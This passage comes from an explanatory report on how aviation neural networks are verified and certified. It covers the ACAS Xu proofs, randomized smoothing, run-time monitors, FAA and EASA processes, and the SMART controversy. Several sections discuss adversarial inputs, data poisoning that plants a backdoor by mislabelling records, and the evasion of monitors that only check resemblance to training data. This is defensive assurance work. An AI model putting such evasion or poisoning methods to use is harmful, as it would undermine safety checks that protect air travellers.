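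Neural networks are harder to verify because of the non-linear step between layers. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive value (the unit is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero ("off"). When each unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can search for an input that breaks the property. But 300 units have up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations, far too many to check one by one.

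Katz and colleagues reduced this number with a program called Reluplex. It lets the search temporarily break the ReLU rule, then tries to repair each violation. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Often it had to split on only about 10% of the units.

Most leading programs now calculate, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output. If the worst output in the final range still satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation.

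### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu became the standard test case for these methods. It tells a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up the answer in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft equipment. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance *ρ* to the intruder in feet, its direction *θ* and relative heading *ψ* in radians, and the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft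 lose vertical separation.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The third says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" (COC):

$$\left.\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10\\ &v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960\end{aligned}\right\}\ \Rightarrow\ y_{\text{COC}}>\min_{i\ne\text{COC}}y_i$$

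Reluplex searched for an input that met the property's input conditions and for which "clear of conflict" (COC) had the lowest score. It found none in any of the 42 networks the property covered, and the whole check took less than eight hours. The property leaves out three networks for cases where the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for at least a minute, presumably because no turn is needed yet.

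Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of property and network, covering all ten properties. They proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the refutations concerned one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when a much slower intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The remaining refutation revealed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which they planned to correct by retraining. Choosing the right properties was therefore part of the difficulty, because proving a badly chosen one would have been of little use.

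They also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. A network is locally robust at an input *x* if

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\delta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the advisory for } x' \text{ is the same as for } x$$

Three of five arbitrary inputs to one network were robust to changes of up to 0.1 on the network's scale. The other two had adversarial inputs within 0.05. The proof at 0.1 took four hours for one of the three robust inputs. Proving robustness for all inputs at once was possible only for smaller networks.

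None of these proofs shows that the drone avoids a collision. Under the third property, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn to help much. To prove that the advisories keep aircraft apart, researchers must also model how the aircraft move over many successive decisions. Katz and colleagues suggested combining such a model with their proofs in future work.

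### How far verification had scaled by 2026

Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network, on average, to check the first ACAS Xu property. In the 2026 competition, three programs each decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including the property, tested on only one network, that Reluplex had failed to decide. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used a graphics processor and typically needed a few seconds per query.

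The table gives the winner's results on six sets of queries. "Refuted" means that it found an input that violates the property.

| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
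| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters was not difficult, partly because some of its queries changed only a few pixels. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, but they multiply their internal values together, which makes the ranges of possible values harder to calculate. Models that process radio calls or NOTAMs are often transformers too, but far larger ones.

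The programs can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be correct. In 2026, the organizers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one program, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. This could be an advance, but the designers of that query set had removed most images with known attacks, so the scoring would rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove much of the doubt.

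### Why a proof doesn't stop false sensor data

A proof about a network takes the input data as given. If an intruder is really 1,650 feet straight ahead but spoofed data place it two miles to the side, the third ACAS Xu property does not apply, because the reported position lies outside its range. The network may then advise "clear of conflict", which could be correct for the false position, and the proof would remain valid even as the aircraft approached each other.

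Engineers can account for errors up to a known size by proving the property for a wider range of inputs. For example, they could require safe advice for every true position within 500 feet of the reported one. But a spoofer could introduce a larger error, which is also a limitation of the extra margin for a shield.

Forecasting models are also hard to verify because nobody can state the correct forecast for every combination of weather and schedules. Developers can still prove weaker properties, such as that adding a flight to a sector never lowers its predicted traffic. The competition's queries about aircraft parts included a similar check. Such a proof would rule out some strange behaviour but would not show that the forecast is accurate.

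### Smoothing the answer with random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the weights, so it can work on networks that are too large to verify. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. An attacker who shifts the input slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the cloud stays where it was. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the copies, more than half, gives the winning answer, then no change shorter than

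$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter that answer. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

For the sector model's hour that scored −0.6, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves about 99.8% of the copies at "no overload", so *R* is about 0.85. Changing all 200 inputs by 0.06 gives a change of exactly that length, and 0.06 is also the smallest amount that brings the score to zero when every input changes equally. The guarantee is as large as it could be here because the model is linear. It doesn't cover the attack that changed every input by 0.1, which has a length of 1.41.

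Each answer requires many runs of the model, because developers have to estimate *p* from a sample. The 3/*n* rule applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and *R* is 2.7 times *σ*. With 100,000 copies, *R* rises only to 4 times *σ*. Adding more noise also increases *R*, but makes the input less accurate. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.3 means that the model receives a count of aircraft from the north that is typically off by three.

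Smoothing protects only against small changes. An attacker who removed 20 northern flights from the schedule would change that one input by 2.0, far outside the guarantee. The basic method is also designed for models that choose between categories, such as "overload" or "no overload", and needs adapting for a model that predicts a number of aircraft.

### Monitoring the model while it runs

Another approach is to limit the consequences if the model fails. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* describes run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. A monitor checks the function while it runs and switches to a simpler, trusted backup if the function approaches an unsafe condition. The shield is one version of this. For a traffic forecast, the backup could be a conventional count of filed flight plans.

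If engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional means, the system can be safe even though nobody can explain the network. The monitor must interrupt the network early enough for the backup to recover, so some interruptions will be unnecessary. The backup must also handle the traffic the network has created, which may be heavier than the backup could have handled if it had been in control from the start.

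Monitoring also makes the statistical problem smaller. If a model fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, an undetected failure occurs once in 10 million hours. Showing the model's failure rate takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or about eight weeks across 22 centres. To show the monitor's miss rate, testers need 3,000 failures, all caught by the monitor. A model this reliable would take tens of millions of hours to produce 3,000 failures, so testers would have to create most of them artificially. The measured miss rate would then hold only for failures of the same kinds.

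An attacker would look for the others. A monitor that only checks whether an input resembles the training data can be evaded in the same way as the ADS-B detectors. A monitor, like a shield, therefore works best with its own source of data.

### Research for the FAA and EASA

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report on research for the FAA, evaluates current verification methods and newer approaches for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It also assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planned responses to a failure). The report concludes that safety assurance and certification must advance significantly before machine learning can support safety-critical systems, and recommends new AI-specific standards, better ways to handle uncertainty in models, and more research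 on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The research ended in September 2024, too early to include the 2026 verification results.

A second FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), shows how engineers might combine several kinds of evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues consider a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras and neural networks to find the runway's centre line after landing. They argue that analysing the model alone is not enough, and connect its accuracy, robustness and training data to the hazards found in a safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

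The developers' argument has to establish three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have defined the right behaviour, correctness means that the system behaves that way under foreseeable operating conditions, and innocuity means that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Whether the argument covers an attack depends largely on whether the developers count attacks among the foreseeable conditions.

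EASA managed the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find practical ways for developers to meet its guidance. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists a budget of €1.475 million from the European Union and a duration of May 2022 to May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied whether training data are complete and representative, whether a model's performance will carry over to new data, and how robust models and their training algorithms are.

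The project evaluated methods on three uses: speech-to-text for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu), and camera inspection of aircraft for maintenance. According to EASA, the project also planned to draw on a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace that identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet some certification objectives.

Formal methods suit some of the three uses much better than others. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs with physical meanings, so engineers can write a property such as "straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. Whisper Large-v3, the speech model in the Daytona Beach study, has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. In addition, no simple set of inequalities describes every way a pilot might say "descend flight level one hundred" through static. For speech,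 developers will probably have to rely on testing and on confirmation by the controller.

MLEAP's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval*, carries a disclaimer that it expresses the opinion of the organisations that did the work and that EASA provides it for information. Its conclusions are therefore not EASA policy, and a developer who follows its methods still has to persuade the regulator that the evidence is sufficient.

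## How does the FAA assess machine learning?

The FAA both regulates aviation and provides air traffic services, jobs that many countries give to separate organisations. In the UK, for example, NATS handles most of the traffic and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates it. As a regulator, the FAA certifies aircraft and the equipment that private companies design for them. As a service provider, it runs US air traffic control and buys the software that its controllers and planners use. Machine learning tools therefore need certification for use in American cockpits but not in American control centres, where the FAA has to satisfy itself that they are acceptable.

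Suppose a company trains a neural network that reads the ADS-B reports of nearby aircraft, predicts their paths for the next five minutes and warns of conflicts. The company wants to sell one version for cockpits and another to the FAA for its controllers.

### Certifying the cockpit version

The company would apply under Part 23, 25, 27 or 29 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which cover small and large aeroplanes and helicopters and don't mention machine learning. These rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. In its July 2024 AI Roadmap, the FAA notes that the rules remained adequate when software was introduced, and it expects them to be adequate for learned AI too.

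Engineers would then work out what happens to the aircraft if the network is wrong. They sort failures into five classes, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect", and the class determines how rigorous the company's evidence must be. A missed conflict could end in a collision, but a controller and TCAS would normally prevent that, so the company might argue that the failure belongs in the middle class, "major". That argument would be weaker if false ADS-B data could mislead the controller at the same time.

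The class greatly affects how much testing is needed. A common target is no more than one failure per 100,000 hours for major failures and one per 10 million for hazardous ones. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to demonstrate the first target and 30 million to demonstrate the second. With the network running in the background, a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need one year to collect the hours for the first target and 100 years for the second.

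The usual software evidence doesn't work for a neural network because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The FAA instead uses an "issue paper", in which the agency and the company agree on the evidence for one project. Both sides can learn during the project, but issue papers are usually private, so outsiders can't see whether the agreed tests include simulated attacks. If the FAA turns the criteria into special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design, it publishes them.

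The FAA already uses special conditions for cybersecurity. According to GAO's July 2026 report on aviation cybersecurity, the applicant provides a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must reduce each risk to the FAA's satisfaction. In August 2024 the FAA proposed making similar requirements standard for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it had not finalised the rule when GAO reported.

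The proposal covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and the effects of external systems but not physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. The company would have to consider someone replacing the network's weights, but not someone jamming the satellite signals that the network's inputs depend on. A false ADS-B message is harder to classify. The sender falsifies information that the aircraft uses, but an ADS-B receiver accepts messages from anyone, so it is debatable whether the sender has gained unauthorised access to anything.

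After approval, the company has to monitor the network in service, and if it retrains the network on new flights, the new version needs its own safety assurance. A 2024 law requires the FAA to arrange regular screening of aircraft software for signs of compromise. This screening could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it was approved.

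### Putting the ground version into service

Congress gave the FAA its own purchasing powers, so the agency would buy the controllers' version under its Acquisition Management System instead of the general federal rules. That process leads to an In-Service Decision, the formal approval for operational use, but the tool must first pass separate safety and security reviews.

For the safety review, the Air Traffic Organization, the branch of the FAA that runs air traffic control, convenes people who know the operation. They list the hazards, rate the severity and likelihood of each, and record the results in a Safety Risk Management Document. One hazard might be that the tool misses a conflict while a busy controller relies on it. An oversight office outside the Air Traffic Organization has long had the power to check this work, and it must approve some changes, such as new separation minimums.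 This gives the review some independence, although both groups are part of the FAA.

A hazard's likelihood is hard to rate when its cause is an attack, because a trial in ordinary traffic can't show how often someone will attempt one. If the reviewers rated the hazard by severity alone, they would have to treat every conceivable attack as likely.

GAO describes the steps of the security review, which is called an authorisation. The system's owner first rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. That rating determines a minimum set of security controls, such as restrictions on who can log in. Independent assessors test whether the controls work, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risks. After that, the system needs a partial assessment every year and a complete one every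 three years.

These controls would make it harder to break into the tool or tamper with its weights. They offer less protection against a false ADS-B message that arrives through an authorised receiver, because sending one does not require a break-in. An assessor could choose to test the network with adversarial inputs, but the steps that GAO describes do not include such a test.

A ground tool also has to follow federal rules on the government's own use of AI. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, set out its version of these rules in Order 1351.41 in August. The table shows the main documents that govern the two versions of the imaginary tool.

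| Subject | Cockpit version | Ground version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use it | Title 14, parts 23, 25, 27 and 29 | FAA Acquisition Management System |
| Safety | Safety assessment under industry standards; issue papers | FAA Orders 8040.4 and JO 1000.37 |
| Independent oversight | FAA certification staff | FAA Order 1100.161 |
| Security | Special conditions; the rule proposed in 2024 | FAA Order 1370.121B; Security Authorization Handbook |
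| AI in particular | AI Roadmap | Department Order 1351.41; White House memorandum M-25-21 |

### What the Roadmap covers

The Roadmap is the FAA's fullest explanation of how it intends to assess machine learning, but it is mainly about aircraft. Its stated purpose is to find a path to assuring AI "in aircraft and related systems for inflight operations". It mentions that AI might improve safety in air traffic management, but excludes from its scope the use of AI for "the efficient use of airspace", which is the main purpose of SMART. The FAA wrote that a separate AI strategy, then in preparation, would address the agency's wider uses of AI.

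The Roadmap has seven guiding principles, and several limit how much the FAA intends to change. The FAA will use existing aviation requirements except where they prove inadequate, stay within its authority over safety, and rely on industry standards where it can. It will also treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors issues unless AI adds a new risk. This lets the FAA draw on decades of experience with autopilots and warning systems, but it may also lead the agency to mistake a new kind of failure for a familiar one. For example, someone can follow the gradient of a machine learning model's loss function to find inputs that make the model fail, which usually isn't possible with an autopilot.

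Another principle is to avoid describing AI as if it were human. The FAA won't call software a copilot or speak of trusting it, because such language makes it unclear who is responsible. When software takes over a pilot's task, the FAA says, responsibility moves to the system's designer. Responsibility is less clear for ground systems such as SMART, which a contractor designed and the FAA operates, while local managers decide whether to follow its advice.

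The distinction between learned (fixed) and learning (changing) AI matters most for updates. The developer of a learned model may release better versions only as fast as it can assure each one. Nobody can assess every version of a learning model in advance, so the FAA would have to assess the learning process instead. The FAA suggests that learning AI may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification, and gives it lower priority for now. Keeping models fixed also makes poisoning harder, because developers have time to inspect new data before each release.

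The FAA plans to introduce AI step by step, starting where a failure would do the least harm. It suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before anyone uses similar AI on scheduled passenger flights. Less critical functions also need far fewer hours of testing. But experience with ordinary failures may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker has little reason to study the software in an experimental aircraft and may become interested only when airlines depend on it.

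The Roadmap says little about security. The FAA quotes a presidential order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and notes that general AI research covers security as well as safety, but none of the seven principles or the milestones concerns an attacker. The closest item is a research project on "aberrant behavior", meant to catalogue the unexpected things that learned systems do so that designers can prepare for them. Such a catalogue could include adversarial inputs, but the FAA doesn't mention them.

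### The Roadmap's timetable

The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024. In a policy statement, it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, both in their products and in the documents they submit, and announce that it would be directly involved in such projects. A policy memo would list technical points to discuss in an issue paper. The next step, scheduled for early 2026, was one or more position papers to turn experience from several projects into stable policy for particular uses. Advisory circulars, the FAA's usual way of describing acceptable evidence to a whole industry, had no target date. These were targets, so they don't show which documents the FAA finished.

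The FAA wrote that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years (between mid-2027 and mid-2029). Methods for learning systems would take longer. To develop such methods, it proposed studying three typical uses: a network that replaces a slow calculation, a network that recognizes things in images, and a network that interprets an aircraft's surroundings. The ACAS Xu networks, which replaced a large table, resemble the first. Traffic forecasting doesn't fit neatly into any of the three.

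Some of the planned research has produced results. The runway alignment study is the kind of case study the FAA said it wanted for its "overarching properties" method. The June 2026 report on safety-critical airborne systems covers formal verification and run-time monitoring, which are also on the Roadmap's research list.

The Roadmap refers repeatedly to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the aviation regulations on which the certification route depends. It had more effect on the government's own use of AI, where new White House memoranda replaced the earlier ones and the Transportation Department wrote its 2026 policy to match.

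### Does the Transportation Department's AI policy cover SMART?

Order 1351.41 seems to cover SMART, though it doesn't mention it. The policy applies in all of the department's agencies to AI that employees and contractors use on the department's information systems. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to AI that regulated companies develop, so it wouldn't cover the cockpit version of the imaginary tool. SMART runs in the cloud and was built by a contractor, but FAA staff use it for the FAA's own work, so it would be odd not to treat it as a departmental system.

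It is less clear when the policy's duties began. The header is dated 26 August 2026, but the effective date is still given as "July XX". SMART went into use 26 days later, on 21 September. If it counts as a new tool, the FAA's lawyers should have reviewed it before deployment, and someone with the proper authority should have approved its use. If it counts as an existing tool because the FAA bought it in June, the agency has six months to report it and must make it comply "as soon as practicable". The six months would end in February 2027, more than three months after SMART reached all 22 centres.

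Either way, the FAA would largely supervise itself. The Department of Transportation's chief AI officer approves new uses of AI elsewhere in the department but delegates that power for FAA uses, because the FAA has independent legal authority. The FAA also has its own purchasing system. The department can still require an entry in its public inventory of AI uses, and its chief AI officer must audit the policy every year.

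The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which the U.S. Department of Transportation defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, safety or critical infrastructure. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen House Democrats pointed out that White House memorandum M-25-21 classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, carry out an impact assessment with independent review and train its operators. An agency that decides a listed use isn't high-impact must put that decision in writing.

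The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the category because managers can decline its recommendations, so its output may be only one of several considerations. The FAA also says the tool is separate from the systems that control traffic. However, managers around Atlanta accepted most of the recommendations that Delta counted, so SMART's output may often be the main reason a flight changes its route. If the FAA made a written determination, it would show which view the agency took.

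High-impact status would trigger testing and outside review, but these wouldn't necessarily cover deliberate attacks. Order 1351.41 makes the department's chief information security officer responsible for protecting AI and responding to incidents, but it doesn't specifically require testing for adversarial inputs or poisoned training data.

### Gaps in the FAA's security checks

Even a good authorisation process protects a tool only if the FAA carries it out. GAO found that the FAA's written procedures for aircraft and ground systems match all the main federal and industry practices for managing cybersecurity risk. But when GAO examined the records of eight FAA systems, only one had a current assessment.

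| What GAO found | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Current assessment | 1 |
| In operation without an initial authorisation | 2 |
| No annual assessment | 4 |
| No annual assessment, and no reauthorisation after three years | 1 |

Two of the four systems without an annual assessment were "mission critical" (vital to air travel) and high-impact (a compromise could be catastrophic). Without an annual assessment, the FAA lacks recent evidence that a system is secure, although the system may still be secure.

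Eight systems are too few to estimate a national rate, and GAO deliberately chose them from different categories. Still, the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If half of the FAA's systems had current assessments, a simple random sample of eight would include at most one such system about 3.5% of the time. The sample did not include SMART because the tool went into use two months after GAO published its findings.

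The FAA has also been slow to install continuous monitoring. In 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 62 of 85 air traffic systems had no near real-time monitoring for cyber threats. FAA officials told GAO that 20 of the 62 now have it and that seven no longer need it or can't use it, which leaves 35. The FAA had held back partly for safety reasons, because monitoring software can disrupt old systems that controllers depend on.

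GAO also found that the FAA's plan for "zero trust" fully followed only three of seven recommended practices, and that the agency had not updated it since August 2023. Zero trust is a security design in which every user, device and program has to prove its identity before getting access. It would help against someone who steals a password to alter SMART's schedules or weather data, but would do little about an authorised airline or weather provider that sends false values, by mistake or on purpose.

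In its report, GAO discusses testing and using AI but not protecting it. GAO notes that modernising air traffic control will depend on testing technologies such as machine learning, and that FAA researchers have studied how AI could help defend aviation networks. The budget request for the small research programme behind much of this work fell from $6.4 million for 2024 to $4.6 million for 2026. None of GAO's four recommendations to the FAA concerns AI, though all could affect an AI tool that runs on aviation networks. The Transportation Department agreed with all four.

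### The dispute over SMART

SMART is the first large test of the ground route for an AI tool, and most of the argument about it is over evidence that the public hasn't seen. On the day it launched, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called for the FAA to suspend it (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). The controllers' union told NPR the same day that it could not say how SMART would affect its members because it had not been involved.

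Others in the industry were more positive. Airlines for America, which represents the major airlines, told NPR that SMART could strengthen safety and efficiency. Dave Riley, a retired controller, played down the fear of AI running out of control, because controllers would still separate the aircraft. But he doubted that the tool would solve larger problems such as the shortage of controllers.

Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer helped lead the letter of 9 October, which asked the FAA to pause SMART. The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They also cited several unnamed sources who said that some safety workers had learned of the launch only days before or not at all. Shepardson (2026),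 in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reports that they asked for an answer by 19 October.

Their questions closely follow the steps of the ground route. They asked who made the In-Service Decision and when, whether anyone had signed a Safety Risk Management Document, and whether the FAA had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept and which they override. Such a record would let investigators compare SMART's recommendations with what happened afterwards.

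On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to investigate. They wanted it to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART and related platforms, the agency's performance measures, and its strategy for development and deployment (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). The FAA did not pause SMART, and four weeks later it extended the tool to the whole country.

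Ryan reports that 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen sent a letter on 24 November asking which data the FAA had used to validate the tool, with a deadline of 30 November. They also raised allegations that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

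The FAA and the Transportation Department have publicly defended SMART mainly by describing its role. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage the airspace, and has since called the tool essentially "dumb AI". The FAA points out that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* reports Bedford's argument for the tool, that better decision-making tools will lead to much better decisions.

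These replies address the fear that software might start directing aircraft by itself, and the published descriptions of SMART support them. But the replies don't provide the validation evidence the lawmakers requested. If SMART's advice improves decisions, as Bedford expects, wrong advice can also make them worse, and the FAA needs to know how often that happens. An advisory tool is a sensible start under the Roadmap's incremental approach. But the FAA also recommends learning from each step before taking the next, and it expanded SMART from three airports to the whole country in 50 days.

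The critics' case has weaknesses too. All the lawmakers who signed the letters are Democrats, writing about a Republican administration's project in an election year, and some of their claims come from unnamed sources. The FAA may also have done every review on the list and withheld the results, perhaps because they contain security details or a contractor's trade secrets. If so, it could settle much of the dispute by showing the documents to the committee in confidence.

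By early December, no FAA answer to the November letter or independent audit of SMART seems to have been made public. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), published a week before the launch, is a separate audit of the wider modernisation programme. It found that the FAA had not developed a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule. The cybersecurity audit lasted 23 months, so if GAO does audit SMART, an audit that began in October 2026 might not end until September 2028.

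## How do European regulators assess machine learning?

The European Commission adopts Europe's binding aviation rules. EASA drafts them and certifies aircraft and some ground equipment, while national authorities oversee most of the organisations that control traffic. Unlike the FAA, these regulators don't run air traffic control, so they don't approve their own tools. EASA has published much more detail than the FAA on how to assess a machine learning model, but most of it is still guidance or a proposal.

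### Four levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much of a decision it leaves to a person. Its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities describes four levels, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, explains their subdivisions. The air traffic examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic example |
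|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting a year of radar recordings into typical routes for a statistical report |
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Labelling aircraft in a digital tower's camera picture |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Recommending reroutes, as SMART does |
| 2A | Carries out some decisions to help a person, who can override it | Sending routine speed instructions while the controller supervises |
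| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and works on it with them | Separating half of a sector's aircraft and agreeing the plan with the controller |
| 3A | Decides by itself, and a person steps in when alerted | Running a quiet sector at night with a controller on call |
| 3B | Decides by itself with nobody involved | Separating delivery drones automatically |

The level depends on the tool's role, not its technology. A neural network that proposes a turn to the controller is Level 1B, but the same network would be Level 2A if it sent the turn directly to the pilot.

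For air traffic systems, EASA rates criticality separately from the AI level, using a software assurance level (SWAL) that depends on how much harm a failure could cause. A conflict detector that only advises a controller may therefore need stronger evidence than a Level 2 tool that automatically tells pilots which radio frequency to use next.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

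### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is EASA's method for showing that developers have built a model properly. In March 2024, EASA described it for Level 1 and 2 machine learning in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing with a company on the evidence for a particular project, much as the FAA does in an issue paper.

Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds another V to make a W, in which one V covers data and training and the other covers turning the trained model into working software. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so it aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds.

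The imaginary sector model, which uses 200 inputs to warn of an overload, illustrates the steps. Before the W begins, its developers would analyse safety, information security and ethics. They should start considering attacks at this stage, asking who could falsify schedules or aircraft counts, who could tamper with the training data, and how this would affect traffic. If they overlook false schedules here, they will have no reason to test for them later.

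The developers then set the requirements. They might require the model to detect 95% of overloads an hour ahead. Based on the security analysis, they might also require that no data source can cancel a warning by itself. This second requirement is easier to test than a general demand that the model be "robust".

The operational design domain sets out the conditions the model must handle. EASA treats it as a substitute for tracing each behaviour to a requirement, because developers can at least show that an input was within the declared conditions. But covering those conditions is hard. If ten conditions, such as wind and traffic volume, each have five ranges, there are almost 9.8 million combinations, far more than the 8,760 hours in a year. Developers have to explain which combinations matter and which can't occur. An attacker may look for an unusual combination within the permitted ranges.

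In data management, the developers collect and label records of past hours, check that they represent the domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. Data management is also the main step for preventing poisoning, because the developers have to protect the records from corruption. Separate sets don't help if a single supplier corrupted the records before the developers divided them. If someone plants a backdoor by mislabelling 100 of 100,000 records, and the final test uses a random tenth of the data, about ten of the false records will be in the test. The model's wrong answers on those records will match the wrong labels and count as correct.

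During training, developers choose the type of model, the loss function and the performance measures, and record the settings so they can repeat the training. An attacker could tamper with the training software or supply a corrupted pre-trained model. The records would help investigators find out later what was changed, but they wouldn't prevent the attack.

Verification starts with the test data. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model might do on new data. One simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, holds with 95% confidence for a test on *n* independent examples:

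$$|e_{\text{true}}-e_{\text{test}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

Here *e*<sub>test</sub> is the error rate in the test and *e*<sub>true</sub> is the error rate on all data of the same kind. With 10,000 independent hours, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points, so a model that was wrong in 2% of the test hours would be wrong in at most 3.4% of similar hours. But neighbouring hours resemble each other. If 24 consecutive hours provide only as much information as one independent hour, *n* falls to about 417 and the bound widens to 6.7 points. Like the 3/*n* rule, the bound does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

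EASA asks for tests of robustness under adverse conditions, including adversarial cases. For these tests, developers would use the attack-based searches and formal proofs from research projects such as MLEAP. EASA doesn't prescribe one attack strength for every tool, so the result depends on what the developers decide an attacker could change.

The developers then turn the trained model into the version that will run in the control centre. They may round its weights to make it faster, or they may move it to different hardware, so they have to check its accuracy and robustness again. A digital signature can show that nobody has replaced the file since that check. After integration, engineers test the whole system, including the data feeds and the display. An attack test at this stage could reveal that the model and its backup use the same corrupted feed.

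Monitoring continues after the tool enters service. In its Asia-Pacific paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. In the sector example, staff could compare each forecast with the traffic that arrived, after allowing for any flights they had moved. They could investigate further when errors clustered around one airline's schedules.

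### The November 2025 proposal

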